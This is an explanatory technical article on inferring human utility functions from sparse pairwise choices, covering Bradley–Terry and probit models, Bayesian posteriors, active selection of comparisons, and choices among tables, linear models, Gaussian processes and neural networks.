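# Learning human utility functions from sparse pairwise comparisons with neural networks

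## What pairwise choices reveal about a utility function

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. Researchers cannot observe these numbers directly, so they estimate them from behaviour. The simplest behaviour to record is a choice between two options, such as two flats or two pictures. Learning a utility function from pairwise comparisons means finding numbers that account for a list of such choices and also predict choices the person has yet to make. Where each option comes with a description, such as a flat's rent, floor area and commuting time, a neural network can take the description and return the number. The main reason for using such a utility network is that it also covers options nobody has asked about.

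In preference elicitation, learning the utility function is more or less the goal. *LILO* (2025), a method for searching among designs on a decision maker's behalf, uses a language model to turn the person's written comments into pairwise labels, then fits a utility function to them. Engineers apply the same idea to designs that are easier to judge than to measure. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) tunes controllers partly from pairwise preferences, and *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026) steers an image generator using a person's choices between pictures. In AI development, the utility network is called a reward model. Developers collect people's choices between two answers from a language model, fit the network to those choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.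 *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) also lists kidney exchange and recommendation systems as uses.

The answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit. A rating out of ten would carry more information if people could give it reliably, but they may not be able to. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) attribute the avoidance of ratings in AI alignment work to fears about noise, calibration and mental effort, and point out that annotators often don't know how to turn the quality of an example into a number. Pairwise statements are easy for people to make, according to *DT-PBO* (2025), a paper on preference-based optimisation.

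### Order and scale

A person's preferences may not fit any utility function. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) gives the conditions under which one exists for a finite set of options: the person never prefers both A to B and B to A, and if they prefer neither A to B nor B to C, they do not prefer A to C. The function is not unique, because any increasing transformation of it keeps the order. For example, the utilities 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 1000 describe the same preferences among three flats. Economists call a utility function ordinal if only the order of its values has meaning, and cardinal if the gaps between them have meaning too.

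The inferred utilities also depend on how the choices were collected. Betancourt (2026) warns in *Discrete Choice Modeling* that people may choose differently in a hypothetical survey than in a shop, and that the order of the questions can matter.

### Two models of choice

People do not always answer the same question the same way, and a model has to allow for that. Modellers usually add a random error to each option's utility each time a person chooses, and assume that the person picks the option with the higher total. They only have to choose a distribution for the error.

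If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell curve, the result is the Bradley–Terry model. The person then chooses A over B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is A's utility minus B's. If the errors are normally distributed, the result is the probit model, and the probability is Φ(d), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Both models can also multiply d by a factor called the choice precision. A person with high precision nearly always takes the better option, and a person with zero precision chooses each option with equal probability. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) writes the probit model as Φ(d/(√2σ)), where σ is the standard deviation of the error on each option, so its choice precision is 1/(√2σ).

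| Utility gap d | Bradley–Terry, precision 1 | Probit, precision 1 | Probit, precision 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.96 |

The Bradley–Terry and probit curves almost coincide once the probit model's precision is adjusted, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice. The curves differ in the tails, so one careless answer can shift a probit fit more. At a utility gap of 5, the person picks the worse option about once in 150 times under Bradley–Terry and once in 740 under the probit model with precision 0.6.

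Thurstone published the work behind the probit model in 1927. Zermelo used the Bradley–Terry model for chess in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton and colleagues collect about two dozen justifications for Bradley–Terry, and a particularly useful one here is that odds multiply. If A's utility is 2 above B's, and B's is 1 above C's, the odds are 7.4 to 1 for A over B and 2.7 to 1 for B over C. The product, 20 to 1, is the odds for A over C. A model fitted to comparisons of A with B and B with C can therefore predict the choice between A and C without any data on that pair.

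### What the answers leave open

Take three flats and four ways of assigning utilities to them under the Bradley–Terry model.

| Utilities of A, B, C | Choice precision | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 13, 11, 10 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 30, 10, 0 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 3, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Adding 10 to every utility changes no predicted choice, and neither does multiplying every utility by ten while dividing the choice precision by ten. No number of answers can remove this shift and scale ambiguity. In *Pairwise Comparison Modeling*, Betancourt (2024) simulated 1,000 choices by six agents among nine alternatives and fitted a model that left both the shift and the scale free. The computation ran without a warning, but the results barely constrained any single utility, and only an arbitrary prior kept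 the estimates finite. Betancourt removes the shift ambiguity by convention, subtracting one option's utility from all the utilities so that this option's utility is zero. For a single person, setting the choice precision to 1 then fixes the scale.

The last row of the table keeps the order of the flats but moves B closer to A, and this changes the predictions. So the choice model gives gaps a limited meaning. A gap of 3 means that the person picks the better option 95 times in 100.

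*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) compares what different kinds of feedback can establish about a reward function. It shows that a person who makes mistakes can supply more information than one who never does. Error-free comparisons give only the order of the options, while errors that become rarer as the gap in utility widens also give the size of the gaps. This result needs unlimited data and exactly the right model of the errors. If a person slipped one time in ten regardless of the gap, their choices would reveal nothing about its size.

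Sixty answers are far from unlimited data. Distinguishing a choice probability of 0.73 from one of 0.88 by frequency alone takes about thirty repeats of the same question, but Whitfill and Slocum note that real datasets typically contain each pair once. When answers are sparse, a fitted model's estimates of utility gaps therefore come mostly from its assumptions and from other, similar pairs.

Whitfill and Slocum also raise a more basic objection, that how consistently people choose one option over another doesn't measure how important the difference is. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling error to the same text with one, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Both choice frequencies are close to 100%, so Bradley–Terry assigns the two improvements the same utility gap. This matters a great deal to anyone who wants to trade one improvement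 against another, though little if the goal is only to predict choices.

Further data, classically choices between lotteries, can give the scale that second meaning. Suppose a researcher offers a person either flat B for certain or a gamble that yields flat A with probability p and flat C otherwise, and varies p until the person is indifferent. If the person maximises expected utility, B's utility lies a fraction p of the way from C's to A's. Indifference at p = 1/3 fits utilities of 3, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, while indifference at p = 2/3 fits 3, 2 and 0. As Skalse and colleagues recall from von Neumann and Morgenstern, preferences between lotteries determine a utility function except for its zero point and unit, which are also the ways Celsius and Fahrenheit differ. A scale derived from gambles may not agree with one derived from choice frequencies.

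Money is another source. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments of how much an annotator would pay to replace one language-model answer with another, and the annotators reported that this took only 6–10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on these sums predicted held-out sums with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. Part of that advantage is unsurprising, since only the first model was trained on sums, but the result does show that the sums were more than noise. The payments were hypothetical, however, and the method assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to the annotator.

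### Bayes' rule for a utility network

With few answers, many utility functions remain plausible, and Bayes' rule states how plausible each one is. Write w for the weights of the network; each setting of w is one candidate utility function. The prior p(w) is the probability of a candidate before any answer. The posterior is its probability afterwards:

p(w | answers) ∝ p(w) × P(answer 1 | w) × P(answer 2 | w) × … × P(answer M | w)

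Each factor is the probability that the Bradley–Terry or probit model assigns to the option the person chose. Multiplying the factors assumes that the answers are independent given the utility function. Ordinary reward-model training leaves out the prior and searches for the single w that maximizes the same product.

To see how the rule works, suppose there are three equally probable candidate utility functions, which assign flats A, B and C utilities of (3, 1, 0), (3, 2, 0) and (1, 3, 0). The person picks A over B. Under the three candidates, that answer had probabilities of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.12, so after rescaling to a total of 1 the posterior is 51%, 42% and 7%. The person then picks B over C, and the posterior becomes 46%, 46% and 8%. The two answers have made the candidate that ranks B above A unlikely, but the other two, which agree on the order and differ on the gaps, are still equally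 probable.

A posterior draw is one complete utility function, picked at random according to its posterior probability. In the example, a draw is (3, 1, 0) 46% of the time. For a network, a draw is one full setting of the weights, which gives a utility to every flat that can be described. A network with thousands of weights has too many candidates to list, so in practice the posterior is represented by a collection of draws, from a sampler or a substitute that needs less computation.

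Betancourt advises computing the quantity of interest in each draw and averaging last. If one draw puts the utility gap between two flats at 0 and another puts it at 6, the choice probabilities are 0.50 and 0.998, which average to 0.75. Averaging the gaps first gives a gap of 3 and a probability of 0.95, which is far too confident.

Much of the literature models the utility function with a Gaussian process, a prior directly over smooth functions, instead of a neural network. Benavoli does too, but notes that the same choice models work with other kinds of learners.

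### Choice noise and model uncertainty

A predicted probability of 50% can arise in two ways. In the first, every posterior draw gives the two flats the same utility, and the person is torn between them. In the second, the first flat's utility is 3 higher than the other's in half the draws and 3 lower in the rest. Each draw then gives a probability of either 95% or 5% that the person will choose the first flat, and these average to 50%. Reporting only the average hides the difference between the two cases. The unpredictability in the first case is choice noise, which would remain even if the utility function were known exactly. Most of the unpredictability in the second is model uncertainty, which is doubt about the utility function itself and which some authors call epistemic uncertainty. More answers reduce model uncertainty but not choice noise.

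In an example from Benavoli, an invented person named Alice has preferences among the 16 whole-degree room temperatures from 10 to 25°C and compares them without error. She answers 19 of the 120 possible pairs (n options make n(n−1)/2), and none of the 19 involves 18°C. Across 60,000 posterior draws, the difference in utility between 20°C and 18°C falls on both sides of zero, so her preference between them remains uncertain. Because her answers contain no noise, all of this doubt is model uncertainty. After 40 answers, the probability that she prefers 20°C is close to 1, although she has still never compared the two.

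### How sparse is sparse

Comparisons are sparse when they cover far fewer than all possible pairs and are too few to determine the network's weights. For example, a small network might take ten numbers describing a flat as input and pass them through two hidden layers of 64 units each to a single output. Including biases, it has 704 weights into the first layer, 4,160 into the second and 65 into the output, for a total of 4,929. Sixty answers supply at most 60 bits of information, with one answer for about every 82 weights. Even if a person compared every pair among 100 flats, the 4,950 answers would amount to only about one per weight.

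The count overstates the difficulty somewhat, because many settings of the weights yield the same utility function. But sixty answers are few even for much simpler models. Ge and colleagues studied linear utility functions, which are weighted sums of m features. When pairs are drawn at random and the answers contain no errors, the number of answers sufficient to predict new choices grows roughly as m divided by the tolerated error rate. For ten features and a 10% error rate, that is about a hundred answers, ignoring constant factors. Recovering the weights themselves is harder, and for many distributions of pairs no polynomial number of answers is enough. With Bradley–Terry or probit errors, even the guarantee for prediction fails unless the distribution of pairs is restricted, because nearly tied pairs produce answers that are close to coin tosses.

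## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Asking about nearly tied pairs wastes questions. So does offering two flats when one is cheaper, larger and closer to work, since almost everyone would choose that one. With sixty questions, the choice of pairs can matter as much as the number of pairs.

### The comparison graph

The comparison graph has a point for each option and a line between any two options the person has compared. If a path of lines connects two flats, the answers along it link their utilities, even if the person never compared those two flats directly.

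Suppose a person compares three flats in Leeds with each other, and three flats in York with each other, but never a Leeds flat with a York flat. The graph is then in two pieces. If a table stores a separate utility for each flat, adding 10 to all three York utilities doesn't change the probability of any of these answers. Each piece of the graph has its own shift ambiguity, and more questions within the two cities cannot remove it.

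A utility network computes utilities from descriptions, so it can connect the two pieces. If the Leeds answers suggest that ten minutes less commuting is worth £50 of rent, the network can apply the same exchange rate in York and place all six flats on one scale. This assumes that the exchange rate is the same in both cities and that the person has no preference between the cities themselves. Only a comparison between a Leeds flat and a York flat can test the second assumption, because any liking for York adds equally to the utilities of two York flats and cancels out.

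Some connected graphs also give more precise estimates than others. Nine comparisons can connect ten flats in a chain, where each flat is compared with the next, or in a star, where one flat is compared with each of the other nine. The estimated utility gap between the first and last flats in the chain is the sum of nine uncertain gaps, while the gap between any two flats in the star is the sum of at most two.

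Statisticians measure this with the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix. Each line has a weight, here the share of questions about that pair. Each diagonal entry of the matrix is the total weight of the lines at one point, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the weight of the line between two points. The eigenvalue is zero if the graph is in separate pieces, and larger the better connected the graph is. Multiplied by the number of options, it is 0.11 for the chain of ten flats, 1.11 for the star, and 2.22 if the questions cover all 45 pairs equally.

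### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend this measure from tables to any family of utility functions, networks included. They define connectivity as

λ = minimum over f and g of E[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var(f − g)

Here f and g are two utility functions from the family, and Δf is the difference between the utilities f assigns to the two options in a pair. The average in the numerator is over the pairs the person was asked about, and the variance in the denominator is over the options for which the researcher wants predictions. Connectivity is therefore close to zero if two utility functions can agree on every pair asked about and still differ widely on the options of interest.

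For a table of utilities, λ is the eigenvalue measure above. For a linear utility function, it is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of feature differences in the asked pairs, after rescaling by the covariance of the features among the options of interest. If rent and floor area always rose together in the same proportion, that eigenvalue would be zero, and no answers could show how much the person values each one separately. There is no formula for a network, so Pukdee and colleagues train two networks to try to minimize the ratio. Enlarging a family of utility functions cannot raise its connectivity. A researcher can therefore compute λ for a linear model first, and if it is low, λ will be no higher for a network that contains the linear model.

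Their error bound assumes that the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the true utility function belongs to the family, and that no utility exceeds B in size. With probability at least 1 − δ,

mean squared error of the predicted gaps ≲ (1/λ) × (1/c) × [R + M√(log(2/δ)/n)]

where n is the number of answers and ≲ hides a constant. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit purely random answers to the same questions. The other two quantities depend only on B: M is log(1 + exp(2B)), and c is p(1 − p), where p is the choice probability at the widest possible gap, 2B. Halving the connectivity doubles the bound. Raising B from 1 to 3 cuts c from 0.105 to 0.0025, because when the person nearly always gives the same answer, the answers reveal little about the size of the gap.

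The bound on errors leads to one on accuracy, meaning the share of pairs that the fitted function puts in the right order. An error in a gap cannot reverse the order of two options if it is smaller than the gap itself, which Pukdee and colleagues call the margin. So for any threshold k,

accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a margin of at least k) − D × C/(k²λ)

where D is a constant and C is everything to the right of 1/λ in the first bound. With sixty answers and thousands of weights, neither bound is likely to give a useful number. They do show which way each factor pushes.

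Pukdee and colleagues then simulated answers about 16 items, using one small network as the true utility function and training another of the same shape on the answers. Spacing the true utilities evenly, without changing their order, raised accuracy, especially with few answers and on the pairs whose utilities had been closest. In another experiment, they varied the losing options from almost entirely poor ones to almost entirely good ones. Connectivity was 3.3 when they drew all options equally often, and 0.03 and 0.006 at the two extremes. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high.

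Choosing the pairs to maximise connectivity helped only where the margins were wide. Where they were narrow, the answers were too close to random for a better set of pairs to improve the fit. A researcher can't widen the margins in someone's preferences but can work on connectivity. However, the simulations used the true utilities to design the pairs, and in practice the researcher is still trying to learn those utilities.

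The same team also tried real preference data. They took 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets of choices between texts, and trained a linear utility function on a language model's fixed numerical representation of each text. Whichever dataset they trained on, they tested on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, one of the four.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
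|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that connectivity and margins both matter. They think SHP beats the first two datasets, which concentrate on safety, because of its connectivity, and UltraFeedback beats SHP because of its margins. The evidence for this is thin. UltraFeedback had an advantage because its pairs matched the test pairs, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly beat HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. The test labels also came from another reward model, not from people. The connectivity estimates are puzzling too. Training pairs distributed exactly like the test pairs would have a connectivity of 1, but the estimate for UltraFeedback was 0.0009, perhaps because the smallest of thousands of eigenvalues is hard to estimate from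 10,000 pairs.

The choice of pairs has one more effect. If no Bradley–Terry model describes the person, it helps determine which approximation the fit settles on.

### What is proved for linear utilities

Ge and colleagues prove how much difference choosing the pairs makes for linear utilities. The difference is largest when the goal is to recover the weights (how much each feature counts) rather than only to predict choices.

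Their example of passive learning failing is the dominated pair, in which one option has more of every feature. If more of every feature is better and every pair is dominated, an error-free person always picks the option with more, whatever their weights are. The answers contain no information about trade-offs, so no number of them will recover the weights.

When errors in the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, they make it possible to recover the weights as well as the size of utility gaps. With m features and n answers, the error in the weights shrinks in proportion to √(m/n), provided that the pairs asked about vary in every direction of feature space. This requirement is again a condition on the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix.

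If the researcher can construct the options and the answers are error-free, a binary search is much faster. The researcher might first ask whether saving £100 makes up for ten more minutes of commuting, then ask about £50 if it does or £200 if it doesn't. Ge and colleagues run such a search along each of m − 1 directions, with each question cutting the remaining range roughly in half. The number of questions grows as m log(√m/ε), where ε is the tolerated distance between the estimated and true weights, which sum to 1. For ten features and ε = 0.1, that means nine searches of four or five questions each, or about forty questions. Halving ε adds about nine more.

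This efficiency disappears when people make mistakes. Ge and colleagues handle errors by repeating each question and taking the majority answer. In the same example, with features between 0 and 1 and a choice precision of 1, the last questions in each search concern utility gaps of about 0.03. The person picks the better option only 50.8% of the time, so each of these questions needs on the order of 14,000 repeats to distinguish that rate from 50%. At ten times the precision, each would still need about 150. The number of questions is polynomial, as the theorem states, but too large for anyone to answer in practice. Repeated answers also aren't independent if the person remembers earlier ones. The method also needs flats with exactly the right differences in features, which may not exist. Ge and colleagues leave neural networks to future work.

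### Choosing the next question

In practice, active selection usually works from a list of real options and a posterior. It goes round a loop:

1. Compute posterior draws from the prior and the answers so far.
2. List the candidate pairs. For 100 flats there are 4,950, though a random few hundred may do.
3. In each draw, compute the probability that the person would choose the first option of each pair.
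4. Give each pair a score based on those probabilities, and ask about the pair with the highest score.
5. Add the answer to the data and start again, until the questions run out or no pair scores well.

The obvious score is how close the average probability is to 0.5, but it mixes choice noise with model uncertainty. Expected information gain separates the two. Write H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) for the entropy of an answer with probability p, which is its unpredictability in bits. The gain is the entropy of the average probability minus the average of the entropies in the separate draws:

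gain = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

| Probabilities in the posterior draws | H(average of p) | Average of H(p) | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half 0.7, half 0.3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Half 0.99, half 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| All 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The first three pairs all have an average predicted probability of 0.5. An answer about the first doesn't help distinguish between the draws, because they all predict 0.5, while an answer about the third nearly rules out half of them.

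*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) describes robots that learn what people want by asking them to compare movements. A comparison provides much less information than a full demonstration, so Bıyık chooses the questions expected to provide the most information. The applications range from simulated driving to leg exoskeletons.

The loop above looks only one question ahead, but a question that reveals little by itself may still set up a very informative one. *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) therefore searches a tree of possible questions and answers, and chooses the question with the largest expected total reduction in uncertainty over the remaining rounds. Each branch needs its own posterior, so the method uses an approximation that takes under a second. The paper reports that this search beat simpler rules on real and synthetic data. However, its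 utility functions are sums of one function per criterion, and the same search with a neural network would take far more computation.

Bayes' rule needs no correction when earlier answers guide later questions, but other statistics can be misleading. In educational assessment, critics have warned that adaptive selection inflates the usual reliability scores. A sensible design includes some randomly chosen pairs and reserves the answers to them for checking the fit.

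### When only the best option matters

Someone who wants to rent one good flat doesn't need an exact ranking of the bad ones. For that person, a better score for a comparison is the expected utility of the best option, which is the higher of the two utilities in each posterior draw, averaged over the draws. If the person answers without error, this is the expected utility of the flat they pick.

Suppose the posterior draws disagree about which of flats A and B is better, and, independently, about which of C and D is better.

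| Pair | Utilities in half the draws | Utilities in the other half | Information gain | Expected utility of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 and 4 | 4 and 6 | 0.47 bits | 6 |
| C and D | 3 and −3 | −3 and 3 | 0.98 bits | 3 |

Information gain favours asking about C and D, where the gap is wide and the answer will be almost free of noise. But A and B are better than C and D in every draw, so that answer can't affect which flat the person should rent. The expected utility of the best option favours asking about A and B.

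A related score, the knowledge gradient, allows for mistaken answers. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. A question's value is the expected increase in the highest average utility among the options. This is calculated by taking the highest average after each possible answer, weighting the two results by the probabilities of the answers, and subtracting the current highest average. Before any question, A and B both average 5. After an answer in A's favour, A's utility has an 88% chance of being 6 rather than 4, so its average rises to 5.76. The question about A and B is therefore worth 0.76, and the question about C and D is worth nothing.

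### How the strategies compare

Jayasinghe and colleagues wanted a full ranking, such as teachers need when they grade essays by comparing them. They used a Bayesian Bradley–Terry model, which has one utility per item and a prior and posterior over those utilities. They fitted it to simulated comparisons of 5 to 25 items, with 5 to 30 comparisons per item, and ran each setting 50 times.

*Learning human utility functions from sparse pairwise comparisons with neural networks* tests six strategies for choosing pairs. Two choose at random, one with repeated pairs and one without. The "entropy" strategy picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, which is not necessarily the pair with the largest information gain. The other three adapt the knowledge gradient to rankings. They favour the pair whose answer is expected to change the ranking most (KG-Tau), reduce uncertainty about ranks most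 (KG-Entropy), or separate the utilities most, relative to their uncertainty (KG-SSR). Calculating these expected effects exactly requires two new posteriors for every candidate pair, or 90 for ten items, so the paper uses a closed-form approximation instead.

The simple entropy strategy recovered the ranking best at every noise level up to 5, on a scale where 15 is the typical spread between items. KG-SSR came next and KG-Entropy last. At a noise level of 10, where the better of two items 15 points apart wins about 86% of the time, KG-SSR recovered the ranking best, but the entropy strategy still better estimated how uncertain each item's rank was.

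The differences between the leading strategies were often small. With ten items, 100 comparisons and a noise level of 10, the entropy strategy put 9% of pairs (about four) in the wrong order, and KG-SSR put 7% (about three) in the wrong order. At a noise level of 5, the figure was 4% for both. At that noise level, the entropy strategy still ordered at least 95% of pairs correctly when 30% of the answers were replaced with random ones, while KG-SSR reached that accuracy only with up to 10% replaced.

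The rule that does not separate choice noise from model uncertainty probably did so well because, with few answers per item, most of the uncertainty about a pair is model uncertainty. The two scores therefore tend to pick similar pairs, but their choices differ more as noise grows.

The strategies that target particular pairs also leave others uncompared. With 15 items and 450 comparisons, the entropy strategy covered only 49% of the possible pairs, and KG-SSR about 66%. The proof that the model converges to the true utilities requires every pair to keep receiving a share of the questions. Choosing one question in five at random raised coverage to 72% for the entropy strategy and 81% for KG-SSR, with final rankings that were about as good or slightly worse.

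These results come from simulated people and tables of utilities. A network shares information between similar options, so comparing every pair is less necessary. But its posterior is harder to compute, and every score above depends on accurate posterior draws.

### Asking how strong a preference is

A researcher can also learn more from each question by recording how strong the preference is. If the person can answer "clearly A", "slightly A", "slightly B" or "clearly B", an answer carries up to two bits of information instead of one. The researcher can then infer preferences between pairs that nobody asked about. For example, a person who strongly prefers A to C and only slightly prefers A to B probably prefers B to C.

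One person may say "clearly" where another would say "slightly" for a preference of the same strength. Response times have a similar problem, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger, but some people are fast anyway. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only the order of the signals within a group, such as one annotator's answers. It ranks the comparisons in a group from strongest to weakest preference and trains the network to put a wider gap between the utilities of the chosen and rejected options when the preference is stronger. The probability of a ranking is a product with one factor for each place, which is exp(gap) for the comparison in that place divided by the sum of exp(gap) over that comparison and everything ranked below it. A dummy entry with a gap of zero always comes last, which pushes the chosen option's utility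 above the rejected one's.

If the network gives a fast answer a gap of 2 and a slow answer a gap of 1, the ranking has a probability of 0.49. Swapping the gaps lowers the probability to 0.22, whereas Bradley–Terry training would rate the two fits as equally good. With only one comparison in a group, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry, so a researcher can mix answers that have a strength signal with answers that don't.

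In simulations with a small network and artificial response times, ResponseRank matched the accuracy of Bradley–Terry training while using 61–83% as much data. Kaufmann and colleagues generated those response times to depend on the utility gap, so the simulations show that the method can use such a signal where one exists. They used MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair of language-model answers, to examine whether real judgments contain such a signal. They scored the resulting reward models on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2.

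| Strength signal | Result on RewardBench 2, against Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 points higher |
| Stated strength, "slight" or "clear" | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Response time | No improvement |

With the agreement signal, ResponseRank also matched Bradley–Terry training using about 30% fewer pairs. But that signal requires four people's answers to each question, so it isn't available for learning one person's utility function. The two signals that one person can supply, response time and stated strength, helped little or not at all. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response times failed because annotators also had to rate strength and give reasons, which made the times less informative, and that a simpler task might work better. Whitfill and Slocum's payment data are more encouraging for stated strength, though they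 asked people for an amount of money rather than a choice between two words.

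## Choosing the form of the utility network

After collecting the answers, the researcher has to choose which family of utility functions to consider. A flexible family is more likely to contain a close match to the person's true utility function, but more of its members will fit the same sixty answers. The usual families differ greatly in how many parameters have to be estimated from the answers. The parameter counts below are for 100 flats with ten features each.

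| Form | Free numbers | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 99 | None about how flats relate to each other |
| Linear function | 10 | Each feature has a fixed worth |
| Linear function with products of features | 55 | The worth of a feature can depend on one other feature at a time |
| Gaussian process | One per flat, tied together | Similar flats have similar utilities |
| Network with two layers of 64 units | 4,929 | Hard to state |
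| Linear head on a pretrained model with 4,096 outputs | 4,096 | Utility is a weighted sum of those outputs |

### A table of utilities

A table stores a separate number for each option, so it can represent any utility function over those options. But each answer affects only the flats connected to it in the comparison graph, and sixty comparisons among 100 flats leave that graph in at least forty disconnected pieces. With ten flats, a table is a sensible choice because there are only nine independent differences in utility to estimate from the sixty answers.

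A neural network is unnecessary when the options form a short, fixed list. A table with one utility per option can represent anything a network can, and it is much easier to fit. Even the Elo system from chess would work, since it only adjusts two ratings after each comparison.

Networks generalise to options nobody has asked about. Elo gives every new flat the same default rating, while a network can score a new flat by its resemblance to flats in the answers. This works only if the descriptions contain what the person cares about. If two flats have the same values for all ten features in their descriptions but one overlooks a railway line, a network has to give them the same utility, however many answers favour the quiet one. An Elo table can rate them differently because it stores a separate rating for each flat.

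### Linear utilities

A linear utility function assumes fixed exchange rates between features, so cutting ten minutes from a commute is worth the same amount of rent whether the commute falls from 90 minutes to 80 or from 15 to 5. Few people's preferences fit this assumption. But sixty answers are enough to give some information about each of ten weights, and the researcher can read the weights and notice if one looks absurd.

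A linear function also can't peak in the middle of a feature's range. If someone prefers a room at 20°C to hotter or colder ones, a utility that is linear in temperature can still only be highest for the hottest room or the coldest. Adding the square of the temperature as a feature solves this and keeps the model linear in its weights, but the researcher has to foresee the need for it.

A utility model that includes products of features lets the value of one feature depend on another. *MiniMax Learning of Interpretable Factored Stochastic Policies from Conjoint Data* (Jerzak, Chandra and Hazra, 2026) uses such a model for conjoint surveys, in which respondents choose between two profiles with randomly drawn attributes. In its example, voters give a political candidate 5 points for being an outsider and 3 for being a moderate, but subract 6 for being both. A moderate outsider therefore gains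 only 2 points, less than a candidate with either attribute alone.

Jerzak and colleagues also compared this model with a transformer, a much larger neural network, on simulated surveys with 500 to 10,000 observations. When the true relationship contained only single effects and pairwise interactions, the simpler model's typical error in estimating the payoff of the best mix of attributes was 0.007, and the transformer's was more than forty times as large. When the true relationship was strongly nonlinear, the simpler model's error rose to 0.55. It is unclear whether the transformer did better in that case, because its error was lower in the paper's averaged results but higher in the breakdown by number of attributes.

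### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process assumes that similar options have similar utilities but does not fix the shape of the utility function. Under this prior, the utilities of any list of options have a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel gives the covariance of two utilities, and a common choice is k(x, x′) = exp(−θ‖x − x′‖²), where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two descriptions. With θ = 1, the utilities of two flats have a correlation of 0.78 if the flats are 0.5 apart, and 0.02 if they are 2 apart. An answer in favour of one flat therefore raises the estimates for similar flats and barely changes the estimates for the rest. Far from any flat in the answers, the posterior is close to the prior and just as uncertain. Computing the posterior involves inverting a matrix with one row for each of the N options in the comparisons, which takes time proportional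 to N³ and memory proportional to N².

That cubic growth in computing time is rarely a problem with sparse answers. Sixty answers involve at most 120 flats, and a laptop can invert a matrix of that size in milliseconds. Ten thousand answers about 20,000 different texts would take more than four million times as long. For data on that scale, Benavoli recommends approximations that summarise the data with a small set of "inducing points", so that computing time grows roughly in proportion to N. Another option is to train a neural network to replace the matrix calculation. *Deep Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning* reports that this gives competitive accuracy in a fraction of the evaluation time.

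The two simpler forms, the table and the linear function, are special cases of a Gaussian process when their parameters have normal priors. For a table with independent priors, the kernel is zero for any two different options. For a linear function, the kernel multiplies the two options' descriptions feature by feature and adds up the products. Adding this linear kernel to the smooth one above gives a linear trend with smooth departures from it, which is often a reasonable description of how people value flats.

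*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) tested a Gaussian process with very few answers from real people. Its kernel was altered so that one reference option always has a utility of zero, which removes the shift ambiguity. Ten people then taught a robot to play a kind of mini-golf. Each person privately gave scores to eight targets and compared pairs of shots. The only information the robot had about each shot was its speed and angle.

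| Model, after 15 questions | Test answers predicted | Rating of its best shot, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, questions chosen by information gain | 74% | 6.9 |
| Linear, questions chosen by information gain | 62% | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |

Each person had only five test questions, so the accuracies of 74% and 62% represent 37 and 31 correct predictions. The task also suited the Gaussian process. A linear function of speed and angle always gives an extreme shot the highest utility, so it can't represent a preference for a target in the middle. It could have done so if its features had been the distances to the targets. The choice of questions affected the accuracy of predicted answers as much as the form of the utility function did.

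In simulations where the true utility was linear, the linear model learned faster and the Gaussian process eventually caught up. Bıyık and colleagues suggest keeping a probability for each form and using the answers to choose between them, but they leave this to future work.

### One network, used twice

A neural network learns its own features through hidden units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function. The network can learn, for example, that commuting time matters only above forty minutes, without anyone specifying that threshold in advance. Its assumptions are harder to state than those of a Gaussian process, because they depend on the architecture, the prior on the weights and the training procedure.

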